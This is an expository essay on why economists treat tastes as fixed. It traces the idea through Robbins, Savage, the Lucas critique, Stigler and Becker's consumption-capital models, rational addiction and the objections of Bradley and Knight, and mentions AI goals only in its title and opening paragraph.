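# Fixed tastes in economics, the endogenous-preference critique, and what the debate implies for AI goals

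## Why economics took tastes as given

Economists usually model choice by taking people's wants as given, along with prices and incomes, and working out what those people will do. They defended this practice for most of the twentieth century, but in the 1970s it drew two kinds of objection. George Stigler and Gary Becker complained that their colleagues stopped looking for explanations too early when they attributed behaviour to taste. Herbert Gintis, later joined by Samuel Bowles, argued that markets, firms and schools help form the wants that the models take as inputs. The assumption also has a counterpart in artificial intelligence, where many researchers treat a system's goals as separate from its knowledge.

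### Preferences, beliefs and constraints

The standard model explains a person's action by her preferences, beliefs and constraints. Her preferences are a ranking of the options. Her beliefs are about what the options are like and what will follow from them. Her constraints include her income, prices, the law and the number of hours in the day. Given her beliefs, she chooses the option she ranks highest among those open to her.

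Suppose Anna buys coffee every morning, then switches to tea. Perhaps the café has doubled the price of coffee, in which case her constraints have changed. Perhaps her doctor has told her that coffee raises her blood pressure, in which case her beliefs have changed, but she cares about her health and pleasures as much as before. Or neither has happened and she no longer likes the flavour, in which case her tastes have changed. A cashier would see the same switch in all three cases, but Anna would respond differently to later changes. A lower price would bring her back to coffee if she switched because of the price, and better medical news would bring her back if she switched because of the warning. Neither would make a difference if she now dislikes coffee.

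Bowles (1998) writes in *Endogenous Preferences* that he takes aspirin because he dislikes pain, but also because he believes that aspirin relieves pain and that the white object in his hand is an aspirin. A liking for ice cream is harder to classify, since he may enjoy it only as long as he believes it does not make him fat. Preferences over goods often depend on beliefs in this way, so it is useful to reserve the word *taste* for the part of a preference that does not rest on beliefs about facts. Anna's preference switched from coffee to tea after the doctor's warning, but her tastes for flavour and for health stayed the same. Most economic models go further and assume that one can specify what a person believes and what she wants independently of each other. This assumption is the belief–taste separation.

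### Five meanings of "fixed"

Economists who call preferences fixed may mean any of the following:

- Preferences are exogenous: they come from outside the model, and nothing inside the model changes them.
- Preferences are stable: a person keeps the same ones over time.
- Preferences are uniform: people have the same ones as each other.
- Preferences are independent of beliefs: what people want does not hang on what they think is true.
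- Preferences are policy-invariant: a new tax, law or rule does not alter them.

Unlike the other four, exogeneity describes a model rather than people, which is one reason the phrase causes confusion. An economist can treat preferences as exogenous while knowing that they change. The British economist Lionel Robbins did so in his 1932 *Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*. He imagined a preacher like Savonarola turning a community of pleasure-seekers into ascetics. The rent of vineyards falls, the rent of quarries that supply stone for churches rises, and the economist keeps using the same categories. The preferences in this example are exogenous, because the change comes from outside the model, but they are not stable.

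Stability over time, uniformity across people and independence from beliefs are separate properties of preferences. A sister who has always loved liquorice and a brother who has always hated it have stable preferences that are not uniform. If everyone lost their sweet tooth at twelve, preferences would be uniform within each age group but unstable over a lifetime. If Anna goes off coffee without hearing anything new about it, her preference is unstable but still independent of her beliefs. If a man enjoys ice cream only as long as he thinks it harmless, and he thinks so all his life, his preference is stable but depends on a belief.

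Policy-invariance is the easiest of the five to mistake for something else, because it is easily confused with stability. Suppose children's liking for vegetables holds steady for forty years under one system of school meals, then rises within two years of a new one. Someone with only the forty-year record would be right to call the preference stable but wrong to conclude that a reform could not change it. Conversely, a liking for loud music that fades with age under every government is policy-invariant but unstable.

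Even the stability of tastes depends on how one describes the options. Jacobs (2016), in *Accounting for Changing Tastes*, points out that a shopper unsurprisingly values ice cream more, relative to winter boots, in July than in January. An economist can call this a change in preferences over goods, or she can include the weather in the description, in which case the shopper's ranking of options such as cool food on hot days and dry feet in snow stays the same all year. Jacobs concludes that stability is, strictly speaking, a matter of definition. That goes a little far for practical purposes, because weather can be measured and an explanation that appeals to it can turn out to be wrong.

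### From Robbins to Savage

Bowles traces the assumption of exogenous preferences to Thomas Hobbes, who asked readers to think of men as if they had sprung out of the earth like mushrooms, already grown. The standard statement for economists comes from Lionel Robbins, who defined economics as the study of human behaviour as "a relationship between ends and scarce means which have alternative uses". Howson (2004), in *The Origins of Lionel Robbins's Essay on the Nature and Significance*, describes this definition as still the most widely used.

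Robbins was writing against Edwin Cannan, who held that economics dealt with the causes of material welfare. On Cannan's view, Robinson Crusoe is engaged in economic activity when he digs potatoes but not when he talks to his parrot. Robbins replied that if Crusoe came home and talked to the parrot on stage for a living, their conversations would have an economic side. For Robbins, conduct is a subject for economists because time and means are limited, whatever the person wants, and so economics is "entirely neutral between ends".

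Robbins therefore concluded that economists need not ask why people value what they do, though psychologists or even physiologists might. Economists take the valuations as "given data", whether the people who hold them are egoists, altruists, ascetics or sensualists. The theory of price still applies to a man who pays a little more than he has to for bread because he cares about his baker's happiness. For more than ninety years, economists have had this answer to critics who accuse them of assuming universal selfishness.

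Robbins did not believe that tastes are stable. He invented an investigator called Blank, who finds that in 1907–08 the elasticity of demand for herring was 1.3, meaning that a one per cent cut in price raised the quantity demanded by 1.3 per cent. Robbins wrote that it would be pleasant to use this figure to predict that a price ceiling will leave a shortage of two million barrels. But he thought the figure had no permanent value, because demand for herring depends on incomes, other foods, transport, cookery, fashion and the buyers' theological views. Borrowing a phrase from the Austrian economist Richard Strigl, he called individual valuations and technical facts "the irrational element" in economic analysis. The tradition thus began with preferences that were exogenous and unstable.

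Economists had long attached numbers, called utilities, to the satisfaction that goods give. By the 1930s many claimed to have dropped the idea, but Paul Samuelson complained in *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour* (1938) that even the most modern analysis showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept". He wanted to assume less, so he proposed to start from what people buy. Suppose coffee and tea both cost £1, and Anna spends £10 a week on seven coffees and three teas. She could have bought three coffees and seven teas for the same money, so her choice reveals that she prefers the combination with more coffee. Later the price of tea rises to £2, and she spends £17 on three coffees and seven teas. She could have bought her first combination again for £13, so this choice reveals the opposite preference. No single ranking of the two combinations fits both weeks.

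This method became known as revealed preference. According to *Not a behaviorist* (Moscati, 2019), Samuelson favoured ordinal utility from about the middle of 1938, using numbers only to show the order of a ranking. The paper corrects the popular story that revealed preference began as the young Samuelson's attempt to free economics from utility altogether.

The coffee example also shows the method's assumptions. Anna may be inconsistent, or her ranking may have changed between the two weeks. Jacobs notes that an economist can only test stability and consistency together. Citing the philosopher Daniel Hausman, he adds that the economist must also assume Anna correctly understood what she was choosing. If she didn't, the economist would mistake a false belief for a taste.

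Beliefs enter the theory explicitly once outcomes are uncertain. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern considered gambles with known probabilities, like bets on a fair die. If a person's ranking of such gambles meets a few consistency conditions, one can assign a utility to each outcome so that she always ranks the gambles by their average utility, weighted by probability. Most real choices don't come with known probabilities. Leonard Savage dealt with those in 1954, and Zappia (2021) recounts how in *Leonard Savage, the Ellsberg Paradox, and the Debate on Subjective Probabilities*.

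Savage's model has states of the world, acts and consequences. Rain is a state, taking an umbrella is an act, and staying dry is a consequence. He set conditions on how a person ranks acts. She must be able to compare any two of them, and if she prefers A to B and B to C, she must prefer A to C. She must also obey what he named the sure-thing principle. Take two acts that have the same consequence if it rains. Replace that shared consequence with a different one, again the same for both acts, and her preference between them should not change. Given some further technical conditions, a person who meets these requirements chooses as though she assigned a probability p(s) to each state s and a utility u to each consequence, and then took the act with the highest value of

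expected utility = the sum, over all states s, of p(s) × u(consequence of the act in s).

An economist can work out a person's probabilities from her choices. If Anna would rather have a bet that pays £50 if it stays dry tomorrow than one that pays £50 if it rains, she thinks dry weather is more likely, since the prize is the same. A lottery with a hundred tickets gives a more precise measure. If she is indifferent between the bet on rain and holding thirty of the tickets for the same £50 prize, her probability of rain is 0.3. Once the probabilities are known, her choices among bets with different prizes reveal her utilities. The theorem gives a single set of probabilities, and it fixes the utilities except for their zero and unit, which are arbitrary, as on a temperature scale.

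This is the most exact form of the separation between beliefs and tastes. When news arrives, the person in Savage's model revises p by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for adjusting probabilities to evidence, and u does not change. But the theorem holds only under its assumptions, and it guarantees only a description of her choices. It does not establish that Anna's mind stores beliefs and tastes separately, or that learning never changes what she wants. The separation also depends on £50 being worth the same to her in rain as in sunshine.

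People also do not reliably meet the conditions. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described bets on the contents of urns in which people's choices fit no single set of probabilities. Savage defended his theory as a norm for rational choice, not a description of how people actually choose. Zappia found in Savage's correspondence that Savage never denied breaking his own axioms when he faced Ellsberg's urns. Economists adopted the theory anyway, and Zappia says it is still the mainstream view.

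### The case for leaving tastes alone

Milton Friedman gave the most practical reason in his textbook *Price Theory*, in a passage that Jacobs quotes. He argued that economists have little to say about how wants form and psychologists have more, so the economist's job is "to trace the consequences of any given set of wants". Robbins had earlier complained that every five years or so somebody announced that psychology had changed its fashion and that economics therefore needed rewriting. If the theory of price requires only that people rank their options, it can survive these changes. *Robbins, positivism and the demarcation of economics from psychology* defends this reasoning as more than a product of 1930s philosophy.

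The argument for taking tastes as given is strongest when psychologists' findings would not change the answer. A price ceiling below the market level produces a shortage of herring whether people buy it from habit, hunger or piety. The argument is much weaker for an advertising campaign or a school system, which may change what people want. When they do, economists need psychologists' findings before they can finish their own analysis.

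Robert Michael and Gary Becker made a different point in 1973. They argued that no social science had a well-developed theory of how preferences form, so anybody free to invoke a change of taste could explain every observation and learn nothing from it. If coffee sales fall in one town, saying that people there have come to like coffee less only restates the drop in sales. An economist who has to hold tastes constant must look at prices, wages, opening hours and rumours about the water. Jacobs, who reports the argument, replies that stable tastes can also be used to explain any observation, because something other than tastes has always changed as well, and a complicated enough preference ranking or a hidden variable can be made to fit any sequence of choices after the event.

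He is right about the logic. A theory is disciplined by having to name a cause that others can measure, and a theory of changing tastes that did so would be as disciplined as a theory of prices. In 1973 there was a fair case that economists had no such theory, and banning explanations that relied on new tastes was a crude but workable way to make them look for measurable causes. Jacobs thinks that models of habit, status and social influence have since made the complaint out of date.

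Neutrality between ways of life is also morally attractive, though Robbins presented it as a point of method. Cannan had refused to count prostitutes' services and the sale of indulgences as economic goods. Robbins answered that an economist may think such things are not good in the ethical sense but must still be able to explain their price. He was just as firm with people whose ends he liked. Josiah Stamp, whose railway company had decided to spare a sixteenth-century house in Birmingham, argued that attention to beauty raises material output in the long run. Robbins replied that sometimes "it is either bread or a lily", and choosing beauty then means accepting less output. An economist who takes ends as given need not pretend that beauty raises output, and need not tell anyone what to want. This neutrality is easier to maintain when a policy doesn't change what people want. When it does,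 respect for their wants gives no guidance until somebody decides whether to count the wants they have before the change or after it.

### Lucas and parameters that survive a change of policy

The most technical argument for taking tastes as given came from macroeconomics. By the early 1970s economists were advising governments using large systems of equations, with coefficients estimated from past data. They used these equations to predict the effects of a new tax or monetary rule. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Lucas objected that the coefficients summarise decisions people made while they expected the old policy. When a new policy changes what people expect, they will decide differently and the coefficients will change, so the old estimates can't be relied on to predict the new policy's effects.

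One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effects of such measures by implicitly assuming that firms regard every tax change as permanent. But a credit meant to fight recessions is useful because it is temporary, which makes firms hurry to buy before it lapses. Lucas assumed a cost of capital of 14 per cent a year, depreciation of 15 per cent, and firms that know the credit will be off for five years on average and then on for one. Under these assumptions, switching the credit on moves investment about four and a half times as much as Hall and Jorgenson's method implies. In the extreme case of a credit that comes often and never lasts, the ratio is about seven. The firms have the same goals in every version and differ only in their beliefs about next year's tax.

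His treatment of inflation separates the two ingredients in a single formula. Suppliers see the price of their own product rise, but cannot tell how much of the rise is general inflation and how much is a real gain for them. They produce more only in so far as they read it as a real gain. Write p for the general price level and p* for the level people expected, both in logarithms. Then

output above trend = θ × β × (p − p*), where θ = τ² ÷ (σ² + τ²).

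Here β measures how readily suppliers shift work and output from one period to another. It reflects technology, such as how well goods keep in storage, and also what Lucas calls "tastes for substituting labor supplied today for supply tomorrow". The other factor, θ, reflects how suppliers interpret a price. It depends on τ², the variance of prices between markets, and σ², the variance of the general price level around what people expected. If the two variances are equal, θ is one half. If an erratic monetary policy then makes σ² three times τ², θ falls to one quarter, because suppliers have learned that most price rises are only inflation. The same surprise in prices now produces half as much extra output, so an economist who estimated θβ in calm years will forecast twice the true effect.

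So the belief term changes with policy, and the term that contains tastes does not. The forecast therefore depends on fixed tastes, which Robbins's economics did not. He had no use for a permanent coefficient and doubted there were any. Yet Lucas did not argue that β is fixed. He wrote that one would expect it to be "reasonably stable" over time and across economies at a similar level of development. In the terms set out above, he was claiming stability and some uniformity, whereas the forecast requires policy-invariance.

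In his 1976 essay, Lucas gave no general list of things that stay constant. His followers did, and called them "deep" parameters. *All New Classical Models Are Subject to the Lucas Critique* (2015), a post on the economics blog Uneasy Money, lists them as tastes, technology and resource endowments, and disputes the belief that models built on them escape the critique. Estrella and Fuhrer (1999) observed that researchers had worked hard to find deep parameters but had done relatively little to check whether the resulting models hold when policy changes. The approach still prevailed, and Sargent's *Macroeconomics after Lucas* (2025) describes how models descended from it underlie much of applied dynamic economics today.

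Lucas and Sargent argued in *After Keynesian Macroeconomics* (1978) that a model is of no value for comparing policies if the adviser using it does not know which parameters stay the same under a new policy, and which change and how. They called the question of whether a given model is structural, meaning that its parameters survive such a change, "an empirical, not a theoretical, one". They conceded that there would have been reason to doubt the theoretical objections if the Keynesian models' coefficients had stayed steady through breaks in the behaviour of policy. But the evidence went against the models. Those of the late 1960s implied that the United States could have 4 per cent unemployment with 4 per cent inflation, whereas the 1970s brought high inflation and the highest unemployment since the 1930s.

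The same test applies to tastes. Suppose an economist estimates a taste parameter before a reform and again some years later, properly accounting for the new prices, incomes and expectations. If the parameter has changed, it was not deep, and a forecast that held it constant fails for the reason Lucas gave. Bowles, on the other side of the debate, also concludes that if a policy affects preferences, nobody can predict its consequences accurately without accounting for that effect. Lucas's argument therefore supports taking tastes as given only where they pass the test, and in 1976 he assumed they would.

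## Stigler and Becker: the same tastes, different costs

A year after Lucas's essay, Stigler and Becker (1977), two economists at the University of Chicago, made a stronger claim about tastes than his forecasts required. Their title, *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, is the Latin maxim that there is no disputing about tastes. Economists had usually read it as advice to stop arguing once a dispute comes down to what people like. Stigler and Becker preferred to read it as saying that people don't argue over tastes for the same reason they don't argue over the Rocky Mountains: both will be there next year, and both "are the same to all men".

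Stigler and Becker claimed that tastes were stable and uniform, two of the five meanings of "fixed". Robbins had believed neither. His economist could attribute a difference in behaviour to taste and stop there, but they wanted her to keep looking for differences in prices and incomes, "often long and frustratingly". They admitted that the search might fail. They could not explain why polygynous families had become so rare, or why blood banks weren't responsible for the quality of their product, and they expected readers to think of a dozen more puzzles. So they took four kinds of behaviour that seemed to require changing tastes (addiction, habit, advertising and fashion) and tried to explain them without assuming that tastes changed.

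### Commodities and shadow prices

Stigler and Becker's thesis is about what people use goods for. It would obviously be false as a claim about the goods themselves, since some people love opera and others dislike it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whether someone prefers a load of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she means to generate warmth, build a shelter or create a sculpture. If she switches from bricks to wood when winter comes, she may have wanted the same comfort all along.

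The two economists therefore used a model of the household that Becker had set out with Robert Michael in 1973. In this model a household buys goods but gets its utility from what it makes with them, which the model calls commodities. In symbols,

U = U(Z₁, …, Zₘ), where each Zᵢ = fᵢ(market goods, time, skills, other inputs).

The Zs are the commodities, such as a warm room or a good dinner, and each function fᵢ describes how much of one commodity the household gets from its ingredients. The Zs aren't sold in shops, so they have no market price, but they do have a shadow price, which is the full cost in money and time of producing one more unit. Suppose a home-baked loaf takes £1 of flour and an hour's work. Its shadow price is £61 for a barrister who could earn £60 in that hour, and £6 for a retired neighbour who values the hour at £5. So the neighbour bakes and the barrister doesn't, even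 though they like fresh bread equally.

Skill also affects the cost. If the barrister learned to bake a loaf in ten minutes, the loaf would cost her only £11. Two people who earn the same wage and use the same shops can therefore face different shadow prices, so an economist who has ruled out differences in taste can look well beyond shop prices to explain why people behave differently.

### Music and heroin

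Alfred Marshall, the leading English economist of the late nineteenth century, observed that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. This looks like an exception to the law of diminishing marginal utility, under which each additional unit of a good adds less satisfaction than the last. Marshall replied that the law assumes a man's character and tastes stay the same, and that music changes them over time.

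Stigler and Becker thought this explained little. In their account, the man has the same tastes as before but has become a better listener. His enjoyment, which they called music appreciation, is M = M(t, S), where t is the time he spends on music and S is his consumption capital, the accumulated skill and experience that make each hour more rewarding. Listening adds to S. So does education, which would explain why educated people consume more "good" music.

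In a simple version, M = t × S, where M is music appreciation, t is hours of listening and S is the listener's music capital. This ignores the fact that listening today also makes tomorrow's listening better. An hour produces S units of appreciation, so if the listener's hour is worth £10, each unit costs him £10 ÷ S. When his capital doubles from 1 to 2, the shadow price falls from £10 to £5. Suppose his demand for appreciation has an elasticity of 2 at every price. Halving the price then quadruples the amount he consumes (2² = 4). Each hour now produces twice as much appreciation, so he needs only twice as many hours. His utility function hasn't changed, though to his friends his love of music seems to have grown with exposure.

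For heroin, Stigler and Becker gave past use the opposite effect. The commodity is euphoria, and using heroin runs down the "euphoric capital" that makes each dose effective. Suppose past use has halved this stock, doubling the shadow price of euphoria. With an elasticity of 0.5, the user cuts his euphoria to 2^(−0.5), or about 0.71 of its former level. But each dose now produces half as much euphoria, so he needs about 1.41 times as much heroin to reach even that lower level.

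If the stock is multiplied by k and the elasticity is e, the output is multiplied by k^e and the input by k^(e − 1).

| Consumption capital | Shadow price | Elasticity of demand | Appreciation or euphoria | Hours or heroin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| doubles | halves | 2 | × 4 | × 2 |
| doubles | halves | 0.5 | × 1.41 | × 0.71 |
| halves | doubles | 0.5 | × 0.71 | × 1.41 |
| halves | doubles | 2 | × 0.25 | × 0.5 |

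The input grows with exposure only in the first and third rows. Stigler and Becker concluded from this that, in their model, heroin use grows because users were insensitive to the price of euphoria from the start. This reverses the common view that heroin makes its users insensitive to price. It follows that a tax or a police crackdown on a harmful addiction mostly takes resources away from addicts, while a tax on a beneficial addiction mostly reduces consumption.

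This simple version would be refuted if laboratory studies showed that a drug's effect weakens with use, and that users still took more of it over time but cut back sharply whenever its price rose. No row of the table fits that pattern. Stigler and Becker suggested using the elasticity to work out whether an addiction is harmful or beneficial, which puts the theory at less risk of refutation. An economist who does this can't then count the same elasticity as evidence for the theory.

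The full model also includes the value of listening as an investment. The shadow price of a unit of appreciation becomes (w ÷ MP) − A, where w is the hourly wage, MP is the appreciation that one more hour produces, and A is the value of the future hours that today's listening will save. A tends to shrink with age and approaches zero at the end of life, so the young have reason to spend more time on music than their present enjoyment justifies. For heroin, the corresponding term is an extra cost, and someone who foresees it may never start. If he foresees it accurately and starts anyway, the model implies that preventing him would leave him worse off, and Stigler and Becker accepted this. They used "harmful" to mean only that consumption reduces the stock.

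### Habit, advertising and fashion

John Stuart Mill had written that rulers follow the maxims and traditions of their predecessors for long periods, even against their own interests. Stigler and Becker answered that it costs time and effort to make decisions, so a person who calculates well will often do what she did last time. They gave the example of a shopper who searches for the cheapest supplier, stays with him for a while as his price drifts upwards, and then searches again. If a search costs C, the lowest price is p, and the price she pays rises by a fraction δ with each purchase, she does best to search once every

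r = √(2C ÷ δp) purchases.

Suppose a search takes £4 worth of her time and the price rises by 1 per cent with each purchase. She should search once in every 10 purchases for an £8 bag of coffee, and once in every 20 for a £2 box of tea. The formula predicts both her habit and when she will break it, whereas an appeal to custom doesn't predict the break. She should be more loyal when buying cheap goods or goods with steady prices.

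The same reasoning can explain why an old man keeps to village ways after the factory arrives while his granddaughter takes to the new life. He need not be more attached to tradition than she is. He has spent decades learning skills that suit the old environment and has few years left in which to earn a return on new ones. This explanation gives us reason to think that people in their sixties will adapt more readily if they expect to live to ninety, which a theory that simply assigns different tastes to the old and the young does not.

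The argument is more strained when applied to advertising. John Kenneth Galbraith had argued that firms use advertising to create wants. Stigler and Becker replied that it supplies knowledge, "whether real or fancied", about what a product will do for the buyer. In their simplest version, the amount of the commodity she gets is Z = g(A) × x, where x is the amount of the product, A is the advertising and g is how much of the commodity she believes each unit provides. The commodity's shadow price is the product's price divided by g. Suppose the commodity is prestige and a pair of shoes sells for £100. If a campaign raises g from 1 to 1.25, the shadow price of prestige falls from £100 to £80 a unit, and she buys more shoes even though her desire for prestige hasn't changed.

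That works well when an advertisement makes a claim, true or false, that somebody could check. But many advertisements show an athlete lacing up the shoes and make no claim. To fit these into the model, an economist has to treat whatever the viewer comes to feel about the shoes as fancied knowledge, and then any change of taste that an advertisement might cause counts as a change in belief. Stigler and Becker did use the model to make one surprising prediction, that firms may have more reason to advertise when they face more competition. They showed that a given rise in g lets a firm raise its product's price by more when buyers can easily switch to other sources of the same commodity. The result depends on an assumption they acknowledged in a footnote, that firms in crowded markets can still make their products stand out.

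Fashion seemed to Stigler and Becker "an especially striking contradiction" of stable tastes, and they offered only tentative comments on it. They suggested that the commodity people seek through fashion is social distinction. A person's distinction is the sum of what her social surroundings give her and what she contributes herself. When others buy the new coat, her surroundings give her less, so she has to spend more to keep the same level of distinction. From this they inferred that fashion should concentrate on goods that other people can see and that wear out fairly soon, which is why there are fashions in clothes but not in automobile pistons, and more fashion in furniture than in houses. They also expected rich countries to pay more attention to fashion than poor ones, because when everybody's income rises, each person has to spend more on distinction than she would if only her own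 had risen.

These are real predictions, since a taste for novelty as such would not imply that fashion excludes pistons. But they follow from the hypothesis that people want distinction, and an economist could accept that hypothesis while believing that some people want distinction more than others, or that they want it less as they get older. So the success of the fashion example is weak evidence for stable and uniform tastes.

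### Rational addiction

Eleven years later, Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, dropped the production function and put past consumption directly into utility. A person's satisfaction at any moment is u(y, c, S), where c is her present consumption of, say, cigarettes, y is her consumption of everything else, and S is the stock left by her past smoking. In the basic version, the stock changes at the rate c − δS, so smoking adds to it and a fraction δ wears off each year. A larger stock makes her worse off at any given level of smoking, which corresponds to what psychologists call tolerance. It also makes the next cigarette worth more to her, which encourages her to smoke again.

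A rational smoker takes account of both effects and counts the future damage as part of the price of a cigarette. Becker and Murphy called a person potentially addicted if smoking more now leads her to smoke more later. Near a steady level of consumption, this happens when

(σ + 2δ) × a > b.

Here a is the amount by which the stock raises the value of the next cigarette, b is how quickly the damage from a further addition to the stock grows, and σ is the rate at which she discounts the future. If a = 1, b = 0.5 and δ = 0.2, the condition reduces to σ > 0.1. Someone who discounts the future at 15 per cent a year is then potentially addicted, and someone who discounts it at 5 per cent is not, although cigarettes affect them in the same way.

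With this result, Becker and Murphy gave up part of the 1977 thesis. Stigler and Becker had written that stable preferences, consistently applied, imply no impatience, and that nobody had explained any significant behaviour by assuming that tastes differ. Becker and Murphy used differences in impatience to explain who becomes an addict, and suggested that alcoholics tend to be present-oriented and joggers future-oriented. They still assumed that each person's tastes are stable, but no longer that everyone has the same tastes, unless impatience doesn't count as a taste.

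Becker and Murphy also came close to reversing the earlier conclusion about price. In 1977 the same general framework had implied that severe penalties for heroin would mainly impoverish addicts, but Becker and Murphy concluded that such penalties greatly reduce long-run demand. If a tax makes a smoker cut back this year, her stock falls, so she wants fewer cigarettes next year and fewer again the year after. The full effect may take years to appear, but it tends to be larger for addictive goods than for others. For cigarettes, they cited a long-run elasticity of about 0.6. Both conclusions were compatible with fixed tastes, and they differed because the equations for the stock differed.

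The model's most distinctive prediction is that smokers who think ahead will smoke less today if they learn that cigarettes will cost more next year, because a habit that will be expensive to keep up is less worth having. A smoker who just follows her habits would not react until the price changed. Gruber and Kőszegi, in *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, showed that the earlier evidence for this effect was very fragile. For a better test, they used monthly data and state taxes that American legislatures had passed but not yet brought into force, and found that cigarette consumption drops when a future increase is announced. *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking* finds that younger and less educated smokers behave much more short-sightedly than older and better educated ones, which is a further reason to doubt that everyone is equally patient.

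So at least some smokers look ahead, but this does not show that their tastes are stable. A woman who expects cigarettes to change her tastes, and dreads it, would also react to news of a tax. So would a man who sincerely plans to quit next year but never does, even though he is not following the single consistent plan that Becker and Murphy described.

Experience plays a large part in this theory. Two people with the same utility function, wealth and prices may end up differently if one of them spent a year under fire in Vietnam, took heroin there, and came home with a large enough stock of past consumption to keep him using it. Becker (1996), in *Accounting for Tastes*, extended the idea to most of life. He argued that past experiences form a person's personal capital, and that the influence of friends, family and others forms social capital. What someone wants depends on both, as well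 as on prices and the goods available. Becker holds that a person who tries a popular new drug or joins an upscale health club changes her future desires. According to Russell Dabbs, Becker had come to think the 1977 approach unsatisfactory because tastes were too important to ignore. Yet Becker reprinted both the 1977 and the 1988 papers in the book, as early chapters of the same project.

### Does consumption capital explain change or rename it?

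An old objection is that this approach only moves the change from tastes to capital. Callahan (2001), in an article also called *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, writes that if he liked chocolate ice cream last year and vanilla this year, he would ordinarily say that his tastes had changed. An economist could reply that he has built up vanilla capital, but nobody needs practice to enjoy vanilla, and the only evidence for the capital would be that he now eats vanilla.

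The algebra of the music example makes the objection exact. The listener's utility is U(M, Z) with M = t × S, or U(t × S, Z). A rival economist who believes that exposure to music changes people's tastes would write a utility function over hours of music and everything else, V(t, Z), that shifts as exposure S accumulates. She can choose V so that it equals U(t × S, Z) at every value of S. As long as the listener does not plan ahead, her model and Stigler and Becker's will predict the same number of hours at every wage and after every history of exposure. Stigler and Becker would say that the cost of appreciation has fallen, while she would say that the listener has come to like music more.

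The two accounts can differ in what they predict only if S, the stock of consumption capital, can be measured independently of the equation. This may be possible for music, because a psychologist can test whether a listener follows a fugue better than he did last year. If the measured skill rises before the listening does, and people who lose their hearing for high notes listen less, then consumption capital explains some of the change in listening. Pharmacologists can similarly measure tolerance to heroin, but there is nothing comparable to measure for ice cream.

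Becker and Murphy anticipated the charge that their theory differs from theories of changing preferences only in language, and they denied it. The rival theories they had in mind describe an addict as two personalities fighting for control, one of which joins Alcoholics Anonymous while the other drinks. In Becker and Murphy's model, the addict has one consistent plan for present and future consumption. This difference is substantive, but it concerns whether people plan consistently, and it doesn't answer the objection that a person whose history alters her wants has changed her tastes in the ordinary sense.

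By 1996 that objection had become hard to resist. If a utility function may include stocks of past experience and social influence, any change in what a person wants can be explained as a change in those stocks, and the function never has to change. Jacobs's point about ice cream and winter boots applies again, with a person's whole life in place of the weather. Becker's function is stable because of what he put into it, so its stability cannot be a discovery about people. He could still discover how the stocks grow and decay, and which experiences add to them.

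In *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (2009), the philosopher Richard Bradley uses decision theory to examine whether economists can explain all behaviour as the maximisation of expected utility with fixed and universal tastes. He sets out three ways a person might revise her preferences, each letting more of her mind change than the one before. Anna's switch from coffee to tea can illustrate them. Suppose she values harmless coffee at 10, coffee that damages her health at −20, and tea at 4. If she thinks the chance of damage is 0.1, coffee is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7, and she prefers it to tea.

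The most restrictive model is classical conditioning, in which Anna learns a fact for certain, such as a test result that she had always thought would make the chance of damage 0.4. Coffee is now worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2, so she switches to tea. Only her information has changed. In the next model, named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, her underlying beliefs can shift as well. For example, something in her doctor's manner might make her more worried without giving her any definite fact. Her values are still the same. In the most permissive model, generalised conditioning, her values can change too. If harmless coffee falls from 10 to 3 because she has gone off the flavour, then even at the original odds coffee is worth only 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × (−20) = 0.7, and she prefers tea.

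Stigler and Becker's thesis requires that one of the first two models be enough for every case, once the economist has described the options properly. Bradley doubts that this makes explanations simpler. If Anna goes off the flavour, an economist who holds her tastes constant must suppose that her beliefs changed, which may be as ad hoc as supposing that her tastes changed, and no better supported by evidence. Jacobs's reply to Michael and Becker rests on the same point. Constant tastes are even less plausible in the case of heroin, because the drug acts on the brain and it would be surprising if it left what a person cares about entirely unchanged.

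An economist who lets values change, however, still has to find the causes of the change, which is what Michael and Becker had asked for. Bradley (2007), in *The kinematics of belief and desire*, treats a change of preference as a matter of judgement, of "making up one's mind", rather than the mechanical output of fixed desires and new information. His model describes how the rest of Anna's preferences should adjust once some of them have changed, but it doesn't explain why she went off coffee. Grüne-Yanoff (2011), in *Preference change and conservatism*, compares Bradley's model with a rival model of how people restore consistency after such a change, and criticises Bradley's as unrealistic and as leaving out an important way in which preferences change.

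### Knight's objection

Frank Knight, who taught at Chicago before Becker and supervised Stigler's doctorate, held a view of wants that fundamentally conflicts with the 1977 paper. He died five years before it appeared, so Emmett (2006) wrote a reply on his behalf in *De gustibus est disputandum*. Emmett imitated the acerbic style of Knight's reviews from the 1920s and 1930s, and attacked the philosophy behind the paper more than its results.

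Knight (1922) provides material for such a reply in *Ethics and the Economic Interpretation*, published 55 years before Stigler and Becker's essay. He called wants "the most obstinately unknown of all the unknowns" in economics, and argued that a science needs a stable subject, whereas wants by nature change and grow. He thought an ordinary person chiefly wants "more, and better wants", strives for what he thinks he ought to want, and often considers someone with the wrong tastes contemptible and deserving of a beating. In Knight's view, only sophisticated people talk themselves into the tolerant belief that there is no disputing about tastes. Econlib (2013) quotes him as writing that we try "to find our real wants, more than to get what we want".

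Stigler and Becker can answer part of this. A man who takes a course on opera because he wants to love it is investing in consumption capital, and he expects to get more enjoyment from each hour of opera later. But he can't work out whether the course is worth the fee unless he already knows how much he values opera appreciation, and Knight's man is taking the course to find out how much he values it. If he has no settled ranking yet, there is no fixed utility function from which to calculate the return.

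Knight's objection has less force over short periods. He pointed out that things that are nearly constant over a few months may have to be treated as variables over longer periods. An economist predicting how many opera tickets people will buy next month at a lower price can safely ignore their search for better wants, but would have to consider it when predicting the effects of a generation of free music lessons.

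### The thesis as a research rule

Stigler and Becker called their thesis "an assertion about the world", which makes it true or false. But they also said that it merely tells economists to apply standard economic logic as widely as possible, and that the choice between their view and the traditional one should depend on which gives more useful results. As a rule for research, it can be worth following even if people's tastes do differ, because it leads economists to look for differences in costs before they explain behavior by differences in taste.

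Judged this way, the rule has a fair record. It led economists to ask why old people adapt slowly and why coats are subject to fashion, and eventually to test whether smokers react to a tax before it takes effect. Stigler and Becker also had a good reason to explain behavior by prices and incomes rather than tastes. Other things equal, a rise in a commodity's shadow price must reduce demand for it, whereas a change in taste could raise or lower demand.

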